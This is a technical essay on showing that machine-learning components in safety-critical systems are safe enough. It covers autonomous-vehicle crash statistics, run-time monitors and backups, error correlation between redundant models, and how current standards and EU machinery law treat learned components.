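### What large fleets can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US areas. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, on surface streets only, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive.

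It reports that Waymo had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies that Waymo had three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Because three is a small count, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is exact, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, where human drivers would have had 1,024. That is a reduction of 82%, with an interval of roughly 79% to 85%.

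The injury result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. However, the reduction varies widely by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes were down by only 48%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still substantial benefit. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate comes from 64 crashes, which is enough to put the reduction between about 60% and 76%. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the study compared a handful of automated crashes with millions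 of human ones, but the larger group adds almost no uncertainty.

Other criticisms are harder to dismiss. The human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive driver. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. Critics have also pointed out that some people drive old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo cites an insurance study that partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

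Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks aggregate figures can make unusual cases seem less important. In the same article, David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate.

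There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets. There is no comparable evidence on deaths, and Waymo itself considers its mileage too small to provide it. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse.

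### Fewer crashes is not a hardware target

Beating human drivers is a much easier standard to meet than a hardware target. Comparing the two requires converting miles to hours. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours.

| | Per million miles | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, any injury | 3.77 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Waymo, any injury | 0.67 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
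| Human drivers, serious injury or death | 0.21 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.011 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Usual ASIL D hardware limit | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁸ |

The last row covers different events from the other rows. The ASIL D limit applies to dangerous hardware failures whether or not anyone gets hurt, while the crash rates include collisions that other drivers caused. A car can also behave dangerously many times without crashing, as Waymo's cars did around school buses. The table therefore compares only orders of magnitude.

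On that scale, human drivers would be in the SIL 1 band for serious crashes. Waymo's rate is about a twentieth of theirs, but still 22 times the ASIL D limit. Even if its cars had had no serious crashes, 13.6 million hours would only show that the rate was below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that it was below 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 300 million hours, or 6 billion miles, without a serious crash. The fleet had driven about 220 million miles by March 2026 and added about 51 million in the next three months. At that pace, 6 billion miles would take nearly 30 years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

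### What survives an update?

Each retraining changes the model and gives it a new, unknown error rate. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant updates or changes in the environment.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because smaller samples would give less certain results. Its figures therefore describe an average of past versions, weighted toward recent ones. If it released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles, or 850,000 hours, at the pace of spring 2026. If a version had no serious crashes in that time, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, only slightly below the human rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶.

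An assessor can reuse old evidence by arguing that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this argument to a car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer. Difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter replace about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's doubt about the comparison remains.

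They leave software updates, which are harder, for later work. Weather records can support the belief that summer is easier, but no such record shows that a retrained model is at least as good as the old one. Developers can run both models on the same recorded situations and examine every case that only the new one gets wrong. This is valuable evidence, but it covers only those situations.

In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad cite a rule for software that has failed and been repaired, which is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. This is more cautious than restarting the count, as developers might want to do. If all failure probabilities are treated as equally likely at the start, one failure raises the total requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229. The rule is still too optimistic if the repair made the software worse.

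A staged release limits the harm if the developers are wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calls this practice "confidence bootstrapping". The new version first runs in a few cars, and each period of safe driving justifies a somewhat longer one. By the formula from Littlewood and Strigini's argument, a version that has run for a million hours without a failure has a 91% chance of completing another 100,000 without one. The company never has to rely on a safe period much longer than the one already observed, but it puts the new version on the road before anyone has shown that its error rate is low.

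Waymo argues that good results on the road build confidence in the process that approves each release, and therefore in the next release. This is reasonable, but the relevant sample is then the number of releases, not miles. Twenty good releases in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 14% of releases are bad. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 good releases in a row, or 25 years at one a month.

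## Can a monitor or a second channel restore the assumption?

Because every retraining weakens the old evidence about a model, engineers often try to make safety depend on something else. They leave the model unproved and add equipment that can overrule it. ISO/IEC describes three such architectures:

- **Conventional backup with switching.** A monitor watches the model and hands over to a function built without AI when it detects trouble. The backup can be as crude as cutting the power.
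- **Supervisor with safe limits.** A conventional function works out which outputs are safe at that moment and confines the model to them.
- **Redundant models with a voter.** Several models do the same job, and a simple program combines their answers.

A design can use a backup, safe limits or redundancy, alone or in combination. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented a draft that reserved redundancy for cases with neither a backup nor known safe limits. That ranking makes sense, because redundancy alone still leaves the decision to learned components.

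### Leaving time to recover

The best-known form of the backup architecture is Simplex, one of a family of methods called run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general pattern:

1. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A verified monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe from where it is heading.
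3. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over. Depending on the design, it gives control back as soon as the system is safe again or waits for a separate release condition.

The switch has to happen well before the accident. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a can stop within a distance x only if

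v² / (2a) ≤ x

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 28.6 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the car can travel 6 metres before it slows down, so the backup has to take over at least 34.6 metres before the point where the car must stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, based on how fast the system's state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

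The boundary is only as accurate as the physical assumptions used to calculate it. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 63 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes a dry road will switch too late.

If the monitor and the backup work, the car still stops whatever the untrusted controller commands. The safety claim then depends on a distance sensor, a speed sensor, a few lines of arithmetic and the brakes. Engineers can specify these parts completely, test them against the specification and add up their failure rates, so it is again reasonable to assume that they behave correctly when healthy. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the monitor takes over the SIL or ASIL originally assigned to the learned component, which then counts as not safety-related, provided the two are sufficiently independent.

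Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can also retrain the main controller's model, or let it keep learning, without having to verify the monitor again.

The idea predates neural networks. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied Simplex to mobile robots. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation drove them. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's plans during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance.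 In their case study, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### Can the monitor tell that something is wrong?

All these monitors check quantities such as speed, position or distance, whose limits don't depend on what the best command would be. Such a monitor would suit the self-adjusting machine table, whose gain crept up until it became unstable. Suppose the table starts with a gain of 5, which keeps it within about 0.2 mm of its target, and does damage once it is 2 mm off. A separate sensor measures its position, and a backup with a fixed gain of 5 takes over at 0.5 mm. By then the gain is about 16, so the motor moves at up to 8 mm per second, and the drift adds 1 mm per second. In the 0.1 seconds before the backup takes effect, the table can travel another 0.9 mm, to 1.4 mm, so the monitor prevents the damage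 without any information about the correct gain.

The monitor cannot catch a missed pedestrian if the distance x in the stopping rule comes from the same learned perception that missed the pedestrian. In that case, x is the distance to the next object the model detected, and the monitor lets the car drive on. A monitor on the machine guard would also miss an undetected person, because the guard's only outputs are "person" and "nobody there", and both are within limits.

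Some checks help a little. People don't vanish, so a tracker can keep a record of someone the detector found a moment ago. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten pictures a second, those fourteen misses would give a monitor 1.4 seconds to identify the problem and act. But a tracker has no record of a worker the detector never found.

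To catch a person the learning system has missed, the monitor needs its own means of detecting people. It must also meet the safety integrity level (SIL) it has taken over, and a monitor that does so could guard the machine by itself.

### Coverage of a model's mistakes

Monitors that fall short of this standard can still reduce the risk. A natural measure is the coverage of functional insufficiencies:

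C = (rate of dangerous model errors that the monitor catches in time) / (rate of all dangerous model errors)

The guard's model misses 10⁻³ people per hour. A monitor with coverage C = 99% would reduce this to 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate is at the upper limit of SIL 1 and is 50 times the hardware figure of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The monitor would need 99.98% coverage to match the hardware.

The formula looks like the one for diagnostic coverage, but the evidence behind it is much weaker. To estimate how well a self-test detects hardware faults, engineers can list the ways each part breaks and inject those faults. A welded contact is also the same fault in every factory. Nobody has a list of the pictures a model gets wrong, and how often they occur depends on the surroundings, so C can change when the guard moves to another factory.

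To have 99% coverage, a monitor must find 99% of the people whom the model misses. Those people are likely to be hard to detect, so a monitor that finds 99% of people overall may have lower coverage. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly recommends judging redundant sensors by the failure conditions they cover, not by how many there are.

Measuring C directly requires observing many of the model's misses. By the 3/n rule, showing that the monitor overlooks fewer than 1% of them requires it to catch 300 misses without overlooking any. The model misses one entry in 10,000, so this takes about 3 million entries. Showing that the monitor catches 99.98% takes 15,000 misses, or 150 million entries, which is as many as testing the model and monitor together as a single system. Developers can avoid that testing only by assuming that the two fail independently.

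### Do separately written programs fail separately?

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on ordinary software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening object. They all worked from the same specification and did not discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and all 27 then ran on a million more.

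Six of the programs never failed, and every one was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight failed at once. Some shared mistakes were in geometry, such as several students forgetting that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

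Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that it didn't make multiple versions useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the entry test. At least two of them failed together on 429 inputs out of a million; if they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Many drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

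Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It removed most individual mistakes but not the one that programs had in common. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest averaged around 416 failures each, close to the worst group's 419.

Uncertainty about whether programs fail independently is a serious problem for a safety claim. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If they fail independently, the probability that a majority is wrong is about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 10⁻². Tests can reveal strong dependence, but not the weak dependence that matters at such low rates. Programs that failed together once in ten million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing.

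### Do different networks and sensors make different mistakes?

Neural networks that learn the same task have even more in common than programs from the same specification. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors was between 0.57 and 0.74, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the networks are always wrong together. Using different architectures hardly changed the correlation. Using separate training data lowered it more, from 0.71 to 0.58 on letters.

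If two networks have the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = ρp(1 − p) + p²

On letters, the most separated networks were each wrong about 10.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of letters, but the errors had a correlation of 0.58, which raises the figure to 6.5%. Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the correlation to zero through training, but the networks then became less accurate. The correlation was close to 1 on the pictures where the networks were most confident. Wrong labels may explain part of that, but it still weakens the hope that two confident networks will rarely be wrong together.

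Those were toy networks given the same pictures. Networks that use different sensors should do better. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide data from real traffic. They ran one detector on camera pictures and another on lidar scans, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

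| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Camera misses that lidar found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 42% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 36% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 72% |

The miss rates look alarming partly because the test was strict. A detector that detected a pedestrian but located them inaccurately still scored a miss. The counts also come from single moments, not from a whole approach to an object. The comparison between columns matters more here. Even within 10 metres, both sensors missed the same object nearly twice as often as independence would predict, a correlation of about 0.16.

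Suppose the guard gets a second model that is as good as the first, and the machine stops if either one sees a person.

| Correlation between misses | Misses per hour | Coverage by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 99% |
| 0.16 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 84% |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 40% |

If the misses were independent, the pair's miss rate would be lower than the hardware figure. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is 50 times that figure. Nobody knows whether correlations measured on detectors that miss a large share of objects apply to models that miss one person in 10,000, so the lower rows are illustrations. It is safer to require developers to demonstrate independence for their own models.

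A single cause can also affect several sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that low sun may blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distance, which is how redundancy should work. But if software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, readings from several sensors can be wrong at the same time.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A monitor can check the model's inputs instead of its outputs. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an image resembles the training data, and switches to the backup if it doesn't. This is a reasonable defence against smoke in the factory or a cover left on the lens.

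Simple limits on acceptable inputs are much less useful against subtle gaps in the training data. ISO/IEC cautions that they are unlikely to reveal such gaps when each input contains many values. For example, in a picture of a worker wearing overalls the same colour as a box, every pixel and every patch of cloth has an ordinary colour, so the limits may not flag the picture even if the training data included no workers dressed that way.

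Many errors also occur on familiar inputs. Only 0.2% of the misses in Herd and colleagues' test happened in fog at dawn or dusk, so a detector that always recognised this fog would have covered almost none of them. Most of the other misses happened in conditions that were common in the training data, which such a detector should not flag.

A monitor that checks the model's own confidence can miss errors, because a wrong answer can come with a high score. Developers can also train a second network to predict when the first will be wrong. The second network is a learned component too, so they have to show that it is sufficiently independent of the first.

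### What caution costs

A monitor's coverage figure means little without its false alarm rate, because a monitor that stopped the machine all the time would have perfect coverage. Suppose the guard's monitor examines ten pictures a second and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000, which causes 3.6 needless stops an hour. If each takes five minutes to clear, the factory loses 30% of its production. Since the model misses someone only once in 1,000 hours, there are about 3,600 needless stops for every miss the monitor could catch. To limit needless stops to one a week, the monitor would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one picture in six million.

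People who work with such a machine will look for a way to switch the monitor off. Uber added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres in response to the same pressure.

Requiring two out of three models to agree reduces false alarms, but the other two can then outvote a model that correctly detects a person. For a guard, stopping when any model detects a person is safer, although a false alarm from any of them will also cause a stop.

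Limits have drawbacks even without false alarms. Jäger and colleagues note that a Simplex system can use its learned controller only within the region engineers have certified for the backup. If they can certify only a small region, the backup is in control most of the time. ISO/IEC warns that overly simple limits can make a system behave like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using machine learning. Some safety filters also switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary.

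Stopping isn't always safe either. A factory machine can stand still, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so its backup may have to keep it circling in safe airspace. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

### When a simple channel is enough

For some hazards, a monitor can be simple, independent and adequate. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

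The untrusted controller in this case was a human pilot, but the system would work the same way with a neural network at the controls. The system has to predict the aircraft's path and compare it with the ground, which doesn't require information about why the aircraft is diving or where the pilot meant to go.

The machine guard could have a similar channel, such as a light curtain across the only entrance that stops the machine when anything breaks a beam, regardless of its colour. If the machine takes half a second to stop and people walk at 1.6 metres a second, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres from the moving parts, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm. If the curtain's dangerous undetected failures come to 20 FIT, the old calculation gives a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which now covers the worker in box-coloured overalls.

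The camera can then do a job that doesn't affect safety, such as slowing the machine when somebody approaches so that fewer people trigger a full stop. This arrangement causes needless stops, because a trolley breaks the beam just as a person does. The arrangement also needs a fixed entrance that nobody can bypass, which is possible around a factory machine but not around a car in a city.

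## How do current standards and laws treat the gap?

A maker who protects people with the light curtain can use the existing standards as they are. If the maker relies on the camera instead, they have to convince an assessor that the camera's recognition program is safe when nothing is broken. Industries differ in what evidence they require and whether it must include a number.

### Three classes of software

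The draft third edition of IEC 61508 repeats in its introduction that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it allows a developer who has met every requirement to claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target. The developer of a SIL 2 function therefore shows by calculation that the hardware meets the target, but can only declare that the software does.

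The declaration is only reasonable if the requirements suit the software. ISO/IEC report that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. Their technical report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is technology that developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II is technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
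- Class III is technology for which nobody knows such requirements and methods.

A product can contain parts of different classes. ISO/IEC put the C++ libraries that run a neural network in class I, but consider the network itself more likely to be class II or III. A model is easier to justify if it rests on a known scientific relationship, as a model that estimates temperature from pressure might. The guard's recognition program doesn't rest on one, because no physical law connects pixel colours with the presence of a person.

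According to the draft scope of Part 1, IEC 61508 applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope doesn't mention class III, so Part 1 offers no way to show that class III software conforms.

A note adds that safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This makes sense because a processor breaks at the same rate whatever it computes. But the maker of the guard could truthfully advertise SIL 2 hardware even though the program misses someone every six weeks, and a buyer could easily think the whole guard is SIL 2. Another note in the draft gives some protection against that misreading, because it states that applying the standard to part of a safety function does not provide a final SIL for that part.

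The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear. Its scope, as published by IEC, lists classes I, II and III in a sentence that does not specify what developers of class II or III have to do. IEC may have resolved this in the final text. IEC's project record still listed the edition as in development after the final vote on Part 1 closed in November 2026. According to the record's summary of changes, the requirements related to the technology classes are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to other documents.

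### Where the model sits in the system

ISO/IEC also classify AI by how it is used. The examples in this table apply their usage levels to the machine guard.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The camera program decides when to stop the machine |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A model checks the camera for a dirty lens |
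| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The camera slows the machine so that fewer people trigger the light curtain |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | The camera counts visitors on a separate computer |

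At level D, developers can use existing methods for all three classes, because the safety function doesn't depend on the AI. At every other level, class II needs additional requirements and class III has no known route. This would rule out even the camera that only slows the machine if its program belonged to class III.

Level D is also the only level at which ISO/IEC allow a model to keep learning in service. This conflicts with one attraction of the Simplex architecture, that the main controller can keep learning behind a verified monitor. A controller that gets worse will trigger the backup more often, and this is the kind of indirect effect that defines level C.

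The effect can be large when the backup rarely has to act. Suppose an emergency shutdown system has a PFD of 10⁻³ and the plant needs it once in ten years. The expected frequency of accidents is

0.1 demands per year × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ per year

If the plant's controller learns badly and causes one demand a year, the frequency rises to 10⁻³ per year, even though the shutdown system and its PFD have not changed.

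*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses level D for a model that shows operators how hydrogen is likely to spread. An independent shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function, so the design allows the model to update itself. The shutdown system works the same way whatever the model predicts, but an operator who trusts a wrong prediction might delay closing a valve and leave the shutdown system to deal with the leak. That would arguably put the model at level C.

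The classification is only an example in a technical report, which sets no requirements. TS 22440 is supposed to set them. According to the original proposal, published by BSI, the British standards body, existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the specification together, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples.

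The published scope of TS 22440 Part 1 lists properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, but no failure rate for the model. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC publishes its third edition before TS 22440 is ready, developers of class II software will be referred to requirements they can't yet use.

### Road vehicles

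ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and is used alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an article in the trade publication Embedded Computing Design, developers must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and show that the car enforces those limits while driving. They must also document where their training data came from and provide evidence that the AI behaves safely across a representative range of conditions.

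According to the same article, learned components need new rules because ISO 26262 assumes deterministic software. This can't be the whole reason, since a frozen network is deterministic too. A bigger problem is that the network has no complete specification.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the three documents to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The developers first decide which parts of the work ISO 26262 still covers. They then assign AI-related safety requirements to the "AI system", an element that contains one or more AI components. Such a system may fall short of these requirements because suitable data are hard to find or because it performs poorly in new conditions. It may also fall short because its developers lack evidence that it complies, even if it would behave safely.

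A component can need this evidence even when ISO 26262 gives it no integrity level. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) consider a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard is that its perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, they rated this hazard "QM" under ISO 26262, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. But their analysis under ISO 21448 found that severe injuries were possible and that drivers could not always prevent them, so the developers would have to assess the remaining risk.

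Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that this risk was too high without measuring it, so their example shows how the procedure works but not how dangerous such software is. The QM rating also depends on how often cars are in that situation. If they were often in it, the rating table in the paper would require ASIL A or B for the same severity and controllability.

For the remaining risk, ISO 21448 lets developers choose a qualitative or quantitative criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles they can use:

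- ALARP means reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable.
- GAMAB means that the new system has to be at least as good as the one it replaces.
- A positive risk balance means that the safety benefits outweigh any new risks.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) compares the added risk of death with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

In its usual railway form, MEM allows a technical system to add no more than about 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. The machine guard misses 8.8 people a year. If 20 workers share those misses equally, each faces 0.44 a year, so meeting the limit requires that at most one miss in 44,000 be fatal. A limit on deaths can therefore be converted into a limit on the model's errors only if someone can estimate how often an error kills.

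Whether a system is judged safe enough can depend on the criterion. Waymo's injury record is strong evidence for a positive risk balance, but its rate of serious crashes is 22 times the usual hardware limit for ASIL D.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe and to have an independent assessor examine it. The argument must address the standard's long lists of hazards and pitfalls. Developers must also choose indicators that would show, once the vehicles are on the road, that part of the argument is wrong. The standard sets no maximum crash or error rate. Its main author, Phil Koopman, warned about relying on aggregate crash figures.

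The rules for cars are still changing. In February 2026, ISO registered proposals for two new parts of PAS 8800, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements (ISO, 2026). Governments are also discussing AI through UNECE, the UN body that hosts negotiations on vehicle regulations. In May, UNECE's *Initial consolidated draft reference document* (2026) set out risks across the life of an AI system, including mistakes in defining its intended use. It was still a working draft in July, when a further UNECE proposal suggested reorganising it around recurring ideas in international standards.

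### Aviation

EASA asks developers for "learning assurance" in its machine learning guidance, a concept paper whose second issue came out in 2024. Learning assurance extends the idea behind development assurance levels to data and training. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process well enough for the system to meet its requirements. The guidance covers models that are frozen when EASA approves them, but not those that keep learning in service.

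Unlike the car standards, it asks for a number that describes the model itself. Developers should provide a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to measure it. For a frozen model tested on n independent inputs, one standard bound is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the chance that the statement is wrong. With 100,000 test pictures and δ = 0.001, the second term is about 0.006. Even a model that made no mistakes in the test could only claim an error rate below 0.6%. A sharper calculation for a test without mistakes gives ln(1/δ)/n, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

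Both figures are per picture and assume that the test pictures are typical of what the aircraft will meet. Neither is close to the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that aviation requires for catastrophic failures. A developer who needs such a low rate has to rely on the rest of the aircraft. In the "No Entry" sign example, Pai relies on the pilots as the main safeguard.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning its guidance into detailed specifications. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, is responsible for a matching process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. That standard also concentrates on models trained before approval.

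### EU machinery law

The machine guard comes under machinery law. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that the old Machinery Directive sets minimum health and safety requirements, while harmonised standards supply the technical detail. For control systems, that detail derives from standards such as IEC 61508.

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to take part in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards. For many other safety components, the manufacturer can carry out the assessment alone.

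Under the Regulation, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must also not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and must allow the machine to be corrected at any time. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions in the risk assessment, and the machine may not change its settings or rules beyond those limits, even while learning, if that could create a hazardous situation. Software that performs a safety function must also allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

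These rules fit the self-adjusting machine table well, because a manufacturer could use its gain limit of 10 to show that every permitted gain is stable. The rules are a poorer fit for the guard, because its program is frozen and so, on a literal reading, its behaviour doesn't evolve. But the recitals justify outside assessment by citing features such as dependence on data and opacity, which a frozen network also has, so a cautious manufacturer would assume that the guard needs outside assessment.

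The Regulation doesn't set a maximum error rate for a learned component. An outside assessor has to decide how many people the guard can miss before it is unacceptable, and would probably look to the same unfinished standards for an answer.

| Instrument | What the developer has to show | Is a number for the model's errors required? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | Class II software meets the additional requirements of TS 22440 | Part 1 sets none for the model alone |
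| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 21448 | The AI meets its safety requirements and the remaining risk is acceptable | Only if the developer chooses a quantitative criterion |
| UL 4600 | A complete argument stands up to independent assessment | The developer chooses the measures |
| EASA guidance | The learning process and the model are sound | Yes, a generalisation bound |
| Regulation 2023/1230 | The component stays within defined limits and passes outside assessment | No |

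### The safety case

Most of these approaches include a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. IEC's draft mentions it as one way to demonstrate conformity. ISO/IEC suggest using one to show that the criteria for accepting a learned component together result in an acceptable risk.

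In Britain, a developer can normally satisfy the safety authorities by following recognised standards, and can argue from first principles where none exist. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards that "alternative safety arguments" have to fill the gap. It groups these arguments under ten "pillars of assurance", including data, algorithmic behaviour, human factors and maintenance. It also warns that following the guide may not be enough to comply with the law.

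Suppose the guard's maker develops a better model, which detects everyone in a test of 3 million entries. The safety case might rest on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware rarely fails dangerously | A calculated PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁷ | The self-tests catch fewer faults than estimated |
| The model misses fewer than one entry in a million | The test of 3 million entries | The test entries were too similar to each other |
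| The factory resembles the test site | An inspection and a rule about overalls | A condition that nobody thought to check |
| Updates do not make the model worse | Both versions run on the same recordings | Situations missing from the recordings |

The failure-rate calculation supports only the first claim. The second claim is also quantified, and its figure just meets the upper limit of SIL 1 at ten entries an hour. The other two depend largely on judgement. Writing them down is still useful, because a factory manager who wants to order new overalls can then see that the guard's safety depends on the overalls' colour.

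But an argument can seem much stronger than its evidence because readers may not notice how quickly small doubts about each claim add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. With ten claims, it could be as low as 50%.

Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

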